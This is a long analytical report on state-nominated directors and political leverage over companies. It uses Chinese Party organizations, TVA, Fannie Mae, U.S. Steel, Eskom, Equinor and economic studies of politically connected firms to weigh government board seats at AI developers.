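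The main question for supporters of state seats is whether a Party organization stops executives from enriching themselves. The most relevant evidence is about pay. Among listed private firms, the gap between high and low earners is smaller where the Party organization has more influence, and this link is stronger where the organization constrains managers' power more. Researchers have also associated Party organizations in private firms with better audits. Both findings are what one would expect if the Party made it harder for executives to overpay themselves or hide things from auditors.

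These findings do not yet prove that a Party organization stops self-dealing. A firm can narrow the pay gap by raising workers' wages to please officials, and an executive can enrich himself without raising his own salary by giving contracts to a company his brother owns. A study of such contracts before and after a firm set up a Party organization for reasons outside its control would be more convincing.

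Findings on innovation are mixed. Listed firms with active Party branches spend less on research but get better results from it. Researchers in China may find it easier to publish favorable findings about the Party than unfavorable ones, so the favorable findings warrant some caution.

Even if Party organizations restrain managers, they may do so only when it suits the Party. Zeng argues in *Corporate Governance in China* that shareholders dominate private companies, while the Party sides either with the company or with workers and other stakeholders, depending on the Party's policy goals. A Party committee might object if a chief executive underpaid his staff, but probably not if he built a secret surveillance tool that officials wanted.

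Aifang Ma (2024), in *“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building*, describes Party building as a means of influence that is less direct and overt than formal regulation and also helps the firms' own position. The Party gets cooperation without having to issue an order, and the firm gains goodwill in return.

### Controls on AI developers in 2026

Like other Chinese companies, AI developers are subject to Article 18. But the strongest controls on them that became public in 2026 were rules on travel, takeovers and exports, imposed from outside the firms.

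China published new travel rules in September that include exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to the country's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The cabinet said the rules were meant to protect sovereignty, security and development interests, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026).

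The details about AI staff come from press reports that cite unnamed sources. InternetUA (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had faced limits on foreign travel since the start of the year. Officials had recently told some executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. The government had grown more worried about losing talent after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. The government eventually made Meta undo the deal.

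The same article cited a Gizmodo report that the internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI over their handling of user queries. The regulator's fund bought into ByteDance and Alibaba, but the regulator did not need a share in either AI company to investigate it.

In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and AI agents. Days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them for use overseas. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could already use DeepSeek online, and that the proposed controls would not cover websites, apps or remote access by software. The controls would cover transfers of the technology itself, such as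 when a foreign firm runs a model on its own servers.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the account said AI companies could continue their business "as usual". But registration gives officials an approval power over one kind of release.

A government can use both board seats and outside powers to influence the same company. State bodies already had directors at two of Alibaba's media units when the travel limits on the company's AI staff began.

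### What would be different in a democracy

In China, political influence is the purpose of these arrangements. The English version of the Party's constitution (Communist Party of China, 2023) calls the Party a "leadership core" that represents the interests of the great majority of the people. On that view, a Party committee that carries out the Party's wishes is serving the public. We therefore can't use the Chinese record to estimate how often a seat created for AI safety would come to serve political ends, because nobody created the Chinese seats to be independent of politics.

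Chinese companies also have fewer ways to resist. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, the company publicly criticized the order. A Chinese firm that publicly criticized the Party would take a much greater risk and could expect little help from the courts or the press. Lin and Milhaupt doubt that the Party would ever let investors hold it legally accountable for interfering in a company.

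The possible benefits also depend on the Party's power. A Chinese executive may listen to the Party committee about his pay because the Party can affect his loans, his permits and perhaps his freedom to travel. A state-nominated director at an American AI firm would have no such power unless the government was willing to use its contracts and permits in the same way. Otherwise, she would have to persuade her colleagues, and the studies of Chinese firms provide little evidence of how often she would succeed.

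## Political appointments at state-chartered and state-backed firms in democracies

In a democracy, a company can sue the government, journalists can expose a minister who asks for favors, and voters can remove that minister. If these checks work, state-nominated directors should be less dangerous there than in Russia or China. The United States, South Africa and Norway all have contested elections, independent courts and a free press, but they give officials very different powers over company boards.

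| Company | What the government holds | Who chooses the directors | Can officials dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Valley Authority | The whole company | The president, with the Senate's consent | Yes, the president has dismissed five since 2020 |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Preferred shares, and rights to buy most of the ordinary shares | The housing regulator | Yes |
| U.S. Steel | One golden share | The president chooses one; the owner chooses the others | Only the government's own director |
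| Intel | About a tenth of the shares | The shareholders | No |
| Eskom | The whole company | A cabinet minister | Yes |
| Equinor | 67% of the shares | An assembly elected by shareholders and employees | Only through that assembly |

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal power company that serves about 10 million people. Its law seems designed to limit presidents' control over it. Under the U.S. Code's *Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933*, the nine directors serve staggered five-year terms and choose their own chair. They also hire the chief executive, who serves at the board's pleasure rather than the president's.

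For years the TVA board was fairly independent. According to Truthdig's *The Nation's Largest Public Utility Is Going Back to Coal*, TVA kept closing coal plants for economic reasons when the first Trump administration wanted them open, and later fell short of President Biden's climate goals. In February 2019 the directors, several of them Trump appointees, voted to close a coal plant in Kentucky days after Trump publicly urged them to keep it.

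In August 2020 Trump fired the chair of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and another director because TVA was giving technology jobs to foreign workers. "Let this serve as a warning to any federally appointed board," he said (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). TVA dropped the outsourcing plan. Trump also told the board to replace the chief executive, Jeff Lyash, immediately, but Lyash kept the job until 2025.

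The choice of his successor led to a more serious conflict. Tennessee's two Republican senators wanted "an interim CEO trusted by the president", according to Fortune (2025). In late March, Trump fired a director, Michelle Moore, without giving a reason. The board still promoted an insider, Don Moul. A day later, Trump dismissed the chair, Joe Ritch, according to Camacho's *Trump fires TVA chair, leaves utility without a quorum* (2025). That left four directors, one fewer than the board legally needs to do business. By June, Trump had fired a third director, Beth Geer, according to the Sierra Club's *Trump’s Intervention Leaves TVA Paralyzed Without Board Members* (2025).

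Camacho called the first two dismissals "perfectly legal" in *Trump kneecaps TVA board ahead of major policy decisions*. The directors' fixed terms therefore did little to protect them. The Senate could not prevent the dismissals, but Trump needed its consent to appoint replacements. The board had no quorum for eight months. In October, Capito (2025), the Republican chair of the Senate committee that oversees TVA, said the board could not plan new power plants or approve very large customers. The Senate confirmed four of Trump's nominees in December.

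On February 11, 2026, TVA's new board voted to keep two large coal plants running past their planned closure in 2027 and 2028. TVA (2026) described the decision as "aligning with the Administration's energy dominance strategy". The board also moved to remove language about renewable energy and diversity from TVA's policies, according to WUOT's *After Trump's shakeup, TVA board votes to keep coal burning* (2026). The day before the vote, Steve Cohen, a Democratic congressman from Memphis, had asked for a delay because the public had been given no notice of the plans (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, *Congressman Cohen Calls on TVA to Pause Vote*, 2026).

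The coal decision may have been sensible. According to Utility Dive, TVA's finance chief told the directors that demand for electricity had risen sharply and that keeping the plants was consistent with TVA's duty to plan at least cost. The vote was unanimous, although the directors remaining after the dismissals were all Biden nominees, according to WPKY's *Despite Growth TVA Facing Board Upheaval*. The forecasts may have persuaded them, or they may have feared being dismissed too. At the same meeting, the board let Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, double the power it draws. A utility has ordinary commercial reasons to sell to a big customer, so this is only weak evidence of a political favor.

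A month later, Trump returned to executive pay. In a memorandum, *Promoting Fiscal Responsibility in Compensation Practices at the Tennessee Valley Authority* (White House, 2026), he told the board to consider a $500,000 cap within 90 days and report back to him within 120. The board was formally free to refuse. Moul, who earned around $5 million, announced his retirement within weeks, according to ExchangeMonitor's *TVA CEO Moul to retire this summer* (2026). We don't know whether the proposed cap was the reason. In November the board made Mike Skaggs the permanent CEO, and its chair praised him for restoring trust with "elected officials", among others, according to Everett's *Browns Ferry veteran Mike Skaggs named permanent CEO of TVA* (2026).

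The law on TVA's board was the same in 2019 and 2026. The main difference is that in 2019 Trump had complained about a decision but had not fired any directors, whereas by 2026 he had dismissed five and appointed four of the people voting.

Bose (2026), in *Blackburn Took Campaign Gifts From TVA Board Nominees While Backing Their Candidacies*, reported that four of Trump's nominees to the TVA board gave money to Republican politicians while the Senate was considering their nominations. One recipient was Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who supported the nominees. The gifts may reflect ordinary party loyalty, but they suggest that Senate confirmation can itself become an occasion for favors. Confirmation is also slow. On December 3 Trump named four more people to the board, which was likely to lose its quorum again in January, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Chattanooga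 lawyer nominated to TVA board* (2026).

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, who can then lend the money again. In September 2008, when both companies were close to failure, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, placed them in conservatorship. Under a law passed that summer, this gave the agency the powers of the companies' shareholders, directors and officers. The agency appointed new boards to run the businesses, but the directors owed their duties to the agency, not to the shareholders. The conservatorship was supposed to be temporary, but it was still in place when Trump returned to office in 2025.

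Bill Pulte became head of the agency in March 2025. Within days he removed 14 directors from the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and made himself chairman of both. He did not need a shareholder vote or the Senate's consent, so both companies still had a working board, unlike TVA. Freddie Mac's chief executive lost her job that week, and Fannie Mae's left in October. In June Pulte ordered both companies to prepare to count borrowers' cryptocurrency as an asset when they assess mortgages. As regulator, he was running the boards he was supposed to supervise, which gave him more direct control than the internet regulator had at ByteDance, where it had a hand in choosing one director out of three.

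Pulte also accused several of Trump's opponents of mortgage fraud and referred them to the Justice Department. They included Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had sued Trump, Senator Adam Schiff, who had led the prosecution in his first impeachment trial, and Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. Trump cited the accusation against Cook when he tried to fire her. All three denied wrongdoing.

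It is hard to say how much the chairmanships contributed to this, because a housing regulator can demand mortgage records without sitting on a board. But once Pulte controlled the boards, the companies had no independent directors who could safely ask how he was using their records. An AI firm's records could be far more tempting, since people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics.

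The courts gave the people Pulte accused some protection. Judges let Cook stay in office while she challenged her dismissal, and in November 2025 a judge threw out an indictment of James because the prosecutor had been unlawfully appointed. Neither ruling affected Pulte's control of the companies.

In June 2026 Trump also made Pulte acting director of national intelligence. Mortgage experts worried that the appointment would delay a planned sale of shares in the two companies (Volkova, *Pulte's new intelligence role clouds FHFA agenda*, 2026). Trump said the appointment was temporary (National Mortgage News, *Trump says Pulte will only be temporary intelligence director*, 2026). Even so, one official had authority over both the country's intelligence agencies and the boards of two huge financial companies. In August the administration dismissed a dozen more officials from Fannie Mae. One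 official said AI had made some of their jobs unnecessary (National Mortgage News, *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from Fannie Mae*, 2026).

### U.S. Steel and Intel

U.S. Steel remained a private company, but the government gained power over it in exchange for approving its sale. On June 13, 2025, Trump made a national security agreement the condition for letting Nippon Steel buy the company, according to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025). The resulting golden share gives the government the vetoes described earlier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the share would also stop the company from changing its name, or from closing plants before certain dates, without the president's consent (The Japan Times, 2025).

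That September the company told 800 workers in Granite City, Illinois, that their plant would stop processing steel in November, but that it would keep paying them. Lutnick called the chief executive, Dave Burritt, and said he would not allow it and Trump would use the golden share, according to Fortune (2025). The company reversed its decision within days. The White House later said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", Transport Topics (2025) reported.

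Lutnick was threatening to use vetoes that Trump had not yet delegated to anyone. The threat worked without a formal refusal of consent, which fits the earlier argument that a golden share can change a firm's decisions even if nobody uses it.

It is less clear that the officials did anything wrong. The steelworkers' union said that the takeover deal required the plant to operate until 2027, according to CBT News. If so, Lutnick was enforcing a promise. Even then, the case would still fit Shleifer and Vishny's model, in which politicians make a firm's owners pay for jobs that win votes. The local Democratic congresswoman, Nikki Budzinski, celebrated the reversal as a hard-fought win.

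Newspapers reported the call, but the administration was proud of what it had done, so the publicity did not deter it. A free press mainly deters officials from making demands they would be ashamed of. An official who secretly asked an AI firm to cut off a critical newspaper would fear exposure, but he might willingly publicize a demand that the firm keep an office open in his home state.

The companies had announced that the government would appoint one "independent director", according to S&P Global. Trump chose David Shapiro of the Commerce Department, who is clearly not independent of the administration, though he may be of U.S. Steel's managers. In his letter, Trump wrote that he himself held the golden share and had the "exclusive right" to fill the seat.

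Intel's agreement with the government, signed two months after the U.S. Steel takeover, gave officials much less power. The government invested $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded to Intel, and received shares but no board seat or special right to information. It also agreed to vote with management on most matters.

The US government got the right to buy another 5% of Intel at a low price if the company gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. This discourages a sale much as a veto would, but the penalty is fixed in advance. Officials could still offer not to use this right, which leaves some room for bargaining.

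### Eskom and the Zondo Commission

Under President Jacob Zuma, who governed from 2009 to 2018, the minister for public enterprises chose the directors of Eskom, the state-owned company that produces most of South Africa's electricity. Officials and private businesspeople worked together at the company. A judicial inquiry led by Raymond Zondo examined what happened there in those years and published its findings on Eskom in 2022.

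The Zondo Commission described a plan that began with the board. In December 2014 the minister, Lynne Brown, appointed a mostly new board. The commission concluded that the Guptas, a business family close to Zuma, had influenced the appointments. In March 2015 the board suspended four senior executives, days after Zuma discussed the idea with Eskom's chairman at a presidential residence. Three of them left for good, and Brian Molefe, the head of the state freight company, took over as chief executive.

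Eskom then put heavy pressure on Optimum, a coal supplier owned by the Swiss company Glencore, by refusing to renegotiate a contract on which Optimum was losing money and demanding about 2.2 billion rand in penalties. After Optimum went into administration, Glencore sold it to Tegeta, whose owners included the Guptas and Zuma's son Duduzane. Eskom helped Tegeta complete the purchase by paying it about 659 million rand in advance for coal, and later settled the penalty claim for a fraction of the original amount.

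At Eskom, the same board seats enabled both political and private capture. Officials used their power over appointments to install cooperative directors and managers, who then used the company to enrich the officials' private allies. The government's directors removed executives who might have obstructed this, and an honest executive had nobody to complain to because the board and the minister above it were involved. Supporters of state seats at AI firms usually imagine a government director who monitors the chief executive, but Eskom shows that such directors can also remove executives who might prevent abuse.

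South Africa's democratic institutions eventually responded. The country's public protector, an independent official who investigates misconduct in government, published a report on the Guptas' influence in November 2016, and Molefe resigned that month. Journalists began publishing a large collection of leaked Gupta emails in 2017. Eskom got a new board in January 2018, and the ruling party forced Zuma out of office a month later. Zuma and the Guptas denied wrongdoing. About three years had passed since Brown appointed the earlier board, which would be a very long time at a frontier AI firm. By then, much of the money was gone and the Gupta brothers had left the country.

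### A board that ministers left alone

Norway's government owns 67% of the oil company Equinor, enough to dominate it, but ministers don't choose the directors themselves or sit on the board. Shareholders elect two-thirds of an assembly, employees elect the rest, and the assembly elects the board. The government is expected to act as an owner only at shareholders' meetings, where other investors can see how it votes.

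This restraint was tested in 2009, when environmental groups asked shareholders to make the company pull out of oil production in Canada's tar sands. A party in Norway's governing coalition wanted the same thing, and the state had enough votes to pass the proposal. The energy minister refused to support it, saying it was a business decision for the board.

Norwegian law does not guarantee such restraint. A determined government could use its votes to replace most of the assembly and, through it, the board. But it would have to do so in public and in several steps, whereas Trump could fire a TVA director immediately. Successive Norwegian governments have also accepted the convention that they should leave business decisions to the company. Restraint was easier in 2009 because the state earned money from the oil, so a government might be less patient with a company whose decisions threatened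 its hold on power.

Keeping ministers at a distance also weakens a check on company insiders. In 2020 a newspaper investigation and an outside review exposed how Equinor had lost about $21 billion in the United States over more than a decade. The government owned two-thirds of the company throughout, but it left the board to supervise the managers.

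## What statistical studies find about politically connected boards and managers

Reporters and judges looked closely at TVA, Eskom and U.S. Steel because officials had intervened there, so these cases can't show how often political ties change what an ordinary company does. Economists have tried to find out by comparing large numbers of firms. Much of their research is about whether knowing a politician brings a company favors, such as contracts or lower taxes. For the dispute over state seats, it matters more whether the company starts to serve the politician's goals. A firm can gain from its connections without changing any decision, and the reverse is also possible.

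### Favors for connected firms

Investors generally expect political connections to raise a company's value. Faccio (2006), in *Politically Connected Firms*, found that across 47 countries, a company's share price rose when one of its large shareholders or top officers entered politics. The rise was especially large if that person became prime minister, according to *The Cost of Political Connections* in the Review of Finance. But people choose when to enter politics, and they may do so when their companies are doing well. Fisman (2001) avoided this problem by using rumors about the health of Indonesia's President Suharto. Bad news about his health had little to do with how well any company was run, yet it lowered the share prices of companies close to him.

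In *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?*, Goldman, Rocholl and So (2009) found that after the very close presidential election of 2000, large American companies whose directors had Republican ties gained value, while those with Democratic ties lost value. In later work, they found that companies tied to the winning party also received more government contracts after the 1994 congressional elections. Because voters decided these elections, the companies' own plans are unlikely to explain the changes. It is harder to separate the effect of the directors' ties from that of the winning party's policies, which may favor whole industries.

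Favors to firms can also make public spending less effective. Choi, Penciakova and Saffie (2024), in *Political Connections, Allocation of Stimulus Spending, and the Jobs Multiplier*, studied the American stimulus program that followed the 2008 financial crisis. When the share of a state's stimulus money that went to politically connected firms was 10 percentage points higher, the spending created 33% fewer jobs. They also compared firms that had given money to candidates who narrowly won state elections with firms that had given to candidates who narrowly lost. Luck largely decides such close races, so the two groups of firms should otherwise be similar.

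Fan, Wong and Zhang (2007) examined 790 newly listed, partly privatized companies in China, about 27% of which had a current or former government official as chief executive. Over three years, shares in the companies led by officials did almost 18% worse than shares in the others. These chief executives were also more likely to fill the board with other officials rather than people with relevant professional experience. This fits the idea that officials ran the companies for political ends, but the state may also have sent officials to companies that were already weak.

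### French chief executives before local elections

Many top managers in France began their careers in government, so the country is a good place to look for favors that companies do for politicians. *The Cost of Political Connections* (Bertrand, Kramarz and colleagues, 2018) covers French listed companies and their plants between 1987 and 2002. It counts a chief executive as connected if he had once been a close adviser to a minister. Schoar (2018), a co-author, wrote in a summary of the study that the 11% of chief executives who had worked in the civil service controlled more than 60% of the assets of listed companies.

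The study compared connected companies with unconnected ones, election years with other years, and closely fought cities with safe ones. Connected companies created more jobs, opened more plants and closed fewer in election years, especially where the local race was close. Powerful mayors received more of this help. Lasting differences between companies, such as size or past state ownership, would not explain why those with connected chief executives hired more just before a close vote.

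The companies did not receive larger subsidies or tax breaks in return, and their sales did not rise. Their return on assets was 1% to 2% lower than at unconnected companies, and it was lower still where more of their employees worked in contested cities. Schoar concludes that the chief executives used company resources to improve their own standing among the political elite. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, managers and shareholders have the same interests, but in France the shareholders seem to have paid for jobs that earned goodwill only for the manager.

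A state-nominated director who hoped for another government post could face the same temptation even if no one gave her an order. Dividing the state's seats between parties might not help much, since the French chief executives also did favors for politicians on the other side.

The evidence on profits is weaker than the evidence on hiring. Companies choose their chief executives, and a company in trouble may look for someone with friends in government. In that case its profits might have fallen anyway. Another possibility is that chief executives usually close plants too quickly and elections prevent this mistake, although the lower profits are evidence against this.

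### Party appointees at Italian banks

Politicians chose the leaders of Italy's state-owned banks, which held 58% of the country's bank assets in 1995. A parliamentary commission filled 131 posts of chairman, vice-chairman and chief executive at three meetings in late 1992. Each party's weight on the commission depended on how many seats it held.

Sapienza (2004), in *The effects of government ownership on bank lending*, compared what state and private banks charged 6,968 companies for credit between 1991 and 1995. Where possible, she compared two banks' rates for the same company in the same year. Otherwise she matched the borrower with a company of similar size and the same industry, region and credit rating. After she allowed for differences between the banks, the state banks charged 0.44 percentage points less, or €4,400 a year less on a loan of €1 million.

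Politicians might have used the cheap loans to reward supporters, but the banks might also have wanted to help companies that private lenders had turned away, or their managers might have been bad at pricing loans. On average, the borrowers were using less than 14% of the credit that private banks had offered them, so most were not short of money. Big companies also got larger discounts, although they usually find it easier to borrow. Both findings make it less likely that the banks were trying to help companies that couldn't borrow elsewhere.

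Sapienza's most direct test of political influence used the chairman's party, which she identified at 36 banks. These banks charged less in provinces where the chairman's party had won more votes. Her estimates imply that a bank with a Christian Democratic chairman charged 0.125 points less in Avellino, where the party had 52% of the vote, than in Bolzano, where it had 7%. This compares the same bank across provinces, so the result can't come from some banks charging less overall than others.

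Openly partisan appointments had a fairly small effect on the average borrower, however. Avellino and Bolzano were where the party's strength was most extreme, and a more typical difference in strength changed the rate by only 0.02 to 0.035 points, or €200 to €350 a year on the same loan. Some borrowers could still have received very large favors, and eight of the state banks in the sample were involved in fraud or bribery scandals.

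### Loans and jobs in Brazil

Politicians who control a bank may also influence the companies that borrow from it. Brazil's president appoints the chief executive and directors of the national development bank, BNDES, and can fire them at will. Carvalho's *The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks* covers a period when about 30% of the country's manufacturing investment was in projects that BNDES helped to finance.

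He wanted to know whether companies hired people in politically useful places in exchange for cheap loans. The law listed certain industries as priorities for the bank, and large companies borrowed the most from it. If the loans explained the hiring, large companies in priority industries should have hired more before elections, and other companies should not have. He tested this with data from a government register of workers, covering 1995 to 2005.

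Large companies in priority industries increased their local workforce by 6.6% to 10% where a governor allied with the president was running for reelection. The increase was clearest where the governor had narrowly won the previous election, and most of it came one to two years before the vote. Smaller companies and those in other industries showed no clear increase. Government bank lending to projects in the allied states rose by about 27% over four years.

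These jobs lasted beyond the election, but the companies then grew more slowly in other states, so their total workforce did not permanently increase. A governor could point to a new factory without voters in another state knowing that they had lost it. Carvalho estimates that 133,000 to 201,000 jobs were involved, or 18% to 28% of all the jobs these companies created.

How the bank made its loans may also have mattered. It negotiated the terms of large loans with each company. Smaller loans went through private banks, and the bank approved some of these automatically if they met fixed conditions. The political hiring appeared among companies that could negotiate. This is consistent with fixed conditions preventing favors but does not prove it, because smaller companies also borrowed less.

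Carvalho could see how much the bank lent in each state but not which company received each loan. He found that other policies, such as tax breaks, trade policy and government purchases, did not explain the hiring. He could not rule out less visible forms of help, and he did not estimate the cost to the economy.

Other research on Brazil is more favorable to state banks. Barboza, Pessoa and colleagues reviewed 70 papers in *What Have We Learned About the Brazilian Development Bank?* (2020) and concluded that the bank's loans generally raised investment, employment and exports, especially when they went to smaller companies. Two of the four reviewers worked at the bank. Joaquim, Netto and Ornelas (2025) studied a sudden increase in lending by the government's commercial banks, meant to increase competition for private banks. More borrowers defaulted, but private banks cut their rates and the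 policy created jobs fairly cheaply. An earlier version of the study found only a small gain in jobs at the companies themselves, so the size of the benefit is not settled. A state bank could serve a public purpose in most years and still help the president's friends before an election.

### Do officials get such favors in rich democracies?

Dinc (2005), in *Politicians and banks*, followed the largest banks in 36 countries from 1994 to 2000. In emerging markets, government-owned banks increased their lending in election years compared with private banks, by about 11% of a government bank's loans. Because he compared banks within the same country, a general rise in borrowing before elections can't explain the difference.

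More than half of this difference came from private banks, though. By his estimates, their lending growth fell in election years by 3.1% of their assets, while government banks' growth rose by 2.4%. A government bank that keeps lending when private banks become cautious may help the incumbents, but it may also protect the economy. Marcelin, Lo and colleagues (2024), who studied lending around national elections more recently, call state-owned banks "credit smoothers". Dinc's result also became statistically uncertain when he chose the banks in two other ways.

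Political motives are easier to identify when lending varies with who holds local office. Bircan and Saka (2019) found that before local elections in Turkey, state-owned banks lent more to companies in provinces with a ruling-party mayor and less in those with an opposition mayor. Jobs and sales fell in the opposition provinces. In Brazil, by contrast, Carvalho found no sign that politicians used loans to punish their opponents.

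Dinc found no election-year increase in state banks' lending in developed economies. He tested measures of countries' institutions but could not show that stronger ones, such as better courts and newspapers, explained this. Another possible explanation is that local governments own many of the state banks in rich countries and may care more about local elections than the national ones he studied. His method would also miss any favors that private banks did for politicians, because he compared state banks with private ones.

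Private banks in France seem to have done favors for incumbent politicians. Using the country's credit register for 2007 to 2017, Delatte, Matray and Pinardon-Touati (2021) found in *Private Credit under Political Influence* that lending to the private sector rose by 9% to 14% in the year when a powerful incumbent faced a contested election. The banks that lent more later gained a larger share of the profitable business of lending to local public bodies.

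The officials could not appoint anyone at these banks, but they controlled business that the banks wanted. The later gains are weaker evidence of a bargain than the timing of the loans, because a bank expanding in an area might win more public business anyway. Even so, the study is serious evidence against the view that private ownership and a democratic constitution are enough to keep companies out of election campaigns.

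### Directors appointed by the US Treasury

These studies all test for harm, and none tests whether a government appointee can make managers behave better. Some evidence on that comes from the 2008 financial crisis, when the US Treasury bought shares in struggling banks. If a bank missed six dividend payments, the Treasury could appoint independent directors to its board.

In *The carrot and the stick* (2024), Mücke, Pelizzon, Pezone and Thakor found that an unusual number of banks stopped at five missed payments. The only plausible reason seems to be that managers wanted to keep the Treasury's directors out. They may have wanted to protect their pay, avoid awkward questions or prevent political interference. Whatever their motive, the power to appoint directors changed what banks did even when the Treasury never used it.

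Banks that received Treasury directors later performed better and paid their chief executives less. This is the best statistical evidence here in favor of state seats, but it does not prove that the directors caused the improvement. A bank that has missed six payments is probably near its worst point and may recover without help. The banks that accepted the directors may also have had less to hide than those that paid in time to avoid them. In a 2021 draft of the study, the appointments "led to" the gains, while in the published version they are only "associated with" them.

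These directors also differed from the ones critics fear, because they were independent and the Treasury could appoint them only after a failure that anyone could verify by counting. An official who disliked a healthy bank's customers could not threaten the bank with such an appointment.

### From banks and factories to AI firms

None of these studies covers AI firms, and most of the connected people in them had no duty to oversee managers. Officials could choose the connected people in only some of the settings studied.

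| Study | Could officials choose the people in charge? | What politicians gained | What the company gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and colleagues, France | No | Local jobs before elections | Nothing measurable |
| Sapienza, Italy | Yes, at the state banks | Cheaper loans for companies in party strongholds | Not measured |
| Carvalho, Brazil | At the bank, but not at its borrowers | Jobs in allied governors' states | Cheap loans |
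| Delatte and colleagues, France | No | More lending before contested elections | More business with public bodies |
| *The carrot and the stick*, United States | Some directors, after six missed payments | Not measured | Better performance, though perhaps for other reasons |

These studies could understate the problem at AI firms. Economists study jobs and loans partly because governments keep good records of them, but no public register would show that a firm had made its model's answers about a minister slightly more favorable, or had given the minister's consultants access to a new model a week early. Such favors would also cost a firm much less than keeping a factory open, so firms might grant them more readily.

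Statistical studies could also miss the main benefit that supporters expect from a government seat on the board, which is preventing a rare disaster such as a coup by a chief executive. Even a study of thousands of ordinary companies would probably not include one such case.

The result for French private banks would probably carry over to AI firms most easily. It requires private companies, officials who hand out profitable business, and an election those officials might lose, but not state ownership or a particular manager's career. American AI firms already work under those conditions. If the result carries over, AI firms may do favors for incumbents even without a government-appointed director, as people who expect soft nationalization would predict.

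But that would not tell us how much a seat adds. To measure that, researchers would have to compare similar firms with and without a government director before the same election. The Treasury's bank directors come closest to allowing this comparison, but the reported results cover pay and performance, not whether those banks lent more where the president's allies faced a close race.

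## Contracts, security clearances and approvals as pressure on disfavored firms

US officials often have leverage over a large company even without a seat on its board, because the company may sell to the government, handle classified information, or need permission to merge or export. Since 2025 the government has used all of these kinds of leverage, both against firms that displeased the president and in bargains with firms that needed his approval.

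### How each lever works

A federal contracting officer can cancel a contract for the government's convenience even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The company can claim payment for work it has done, but not the profit it expected from the rest. Barring a company from future contracts is harder, because the agency normally has to give notice and hear the company's reply. The Supreme Court has held that the government may not end a contract to punish a contractor's speech on public matters, although courts give weight to the government's needs as a customer.

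Executive agencies grant security clearances under the president's authority. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that outside bodies generally may not review the merits of a decision to deny one. An employee who is denied a clearance usually gets an explanation and an internal appeal, and courts can hear some constitutional claims. A company that does classified work also needs its own clearance.

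The government has to win in court to stop most mergers. Broadcasters are in a weaker position, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve any transfer of a station's license and find that it serves the public interest. A company can appeal a refusal, but it usually has no decision to appeal while the FCC is still reviewing the transfer.

The Commerce Department licenses exports of sensitive technology. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's licensing decisions from the ordinary law on challenging agencies in court, so an exporter can do little more than bring constitutional claims or argue that the department exceeded its powers.

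### Law firms that sued and law firms that settled

On March 6, 2025, Trump signed an order against Perkins Coie, a law firm that had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. The order accused the firm of dishonesty and racial discrimination, suspended its employees' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and directed agencies to end contracts with the firm. It also directed agencies to make their other contractors disclose any business with Perkins Coie. The disclosure requirement was probably the most dangerous part for the firm, because its 15 biggest clients all had or wanted government contracts and paid nearly a quarter of its revenue.

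Perkins Coie sued, and Judge Beryl Howell blocked much of the order on March 12. In May she struck down the whole order, finding that it punished the firm for its clients and views and denied it due process. Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued over similar orders and won before three other judges. The government appealed.

Paul Weiss, another large firm, received its order on March 14 and settled within a week. It promised $40 million in free legal work for causes that it and the president both supported, and Trump withdrew the order. Eight more firms made similar deals before receiving any order, bringing the total promised by the nine firms to $940 million. Trump soon suggested that the firms could help with trade negotiations, which fits Shleifer and Vishny's point that a politician can ask for more when no court will enforce the bargain.

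Paul Weiss settled even though courts could act quickly. Perkins Coie had obtained a court order six days after Trump signed an executive order against it, and Paul Weiss made its deal six days after Trump signed the one against it. Paul Weiss's chairman, Brad Karp, told colleagues that the firm probably could not survive a long dispute with the administration, because clients would leave even if it won. Several of the firms that settled earn much of their money from mergers, where clients want lawyers on good terms with regulators.

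### SentinelOne, Paramount and Nvidia

Chris Krebs ran the federal cybersecurity agency until Trump fired him in November 2020 for saying that the presidential election had been secure. In a memorandum of April 9, 2025, Trump accused Krebs of censoring conservatives, revoked his clearance, and suspended the clearances of people at organizations associated with him, including SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where he worked. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect, and it did not sue. Krebs resigned a week after the memorandum, saying that he wanted to fight the matter himself. The government had pushed an executive out of a private company, or at least given him a strong reason to leave, without asking the board for anything.

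Paramount, which owned the CBS television network, needed the FCC's approval for an $8 billion merger with the film company Skydance. Trump was suing CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, and the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had revived a complaint about the same interview. Paramount paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit in July 2025. Skydance then promised the FCC to have no diversity programs, to offer a range of political viewpoints and to employ an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias. The FCC approved the deal on July 24 by two votes to one.

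Carr denied that the lawsuit had affected the review. Anna Gomez, who voted against approval, objected that the conditions gave the government unprecedented control over newsroom decisions. The FCC is not allowed to censor broadcasters, so it could hardly have ordered CBS to change its coverage. But the new owner volunteered the promises, and neither company had any reason to challenge them in court.

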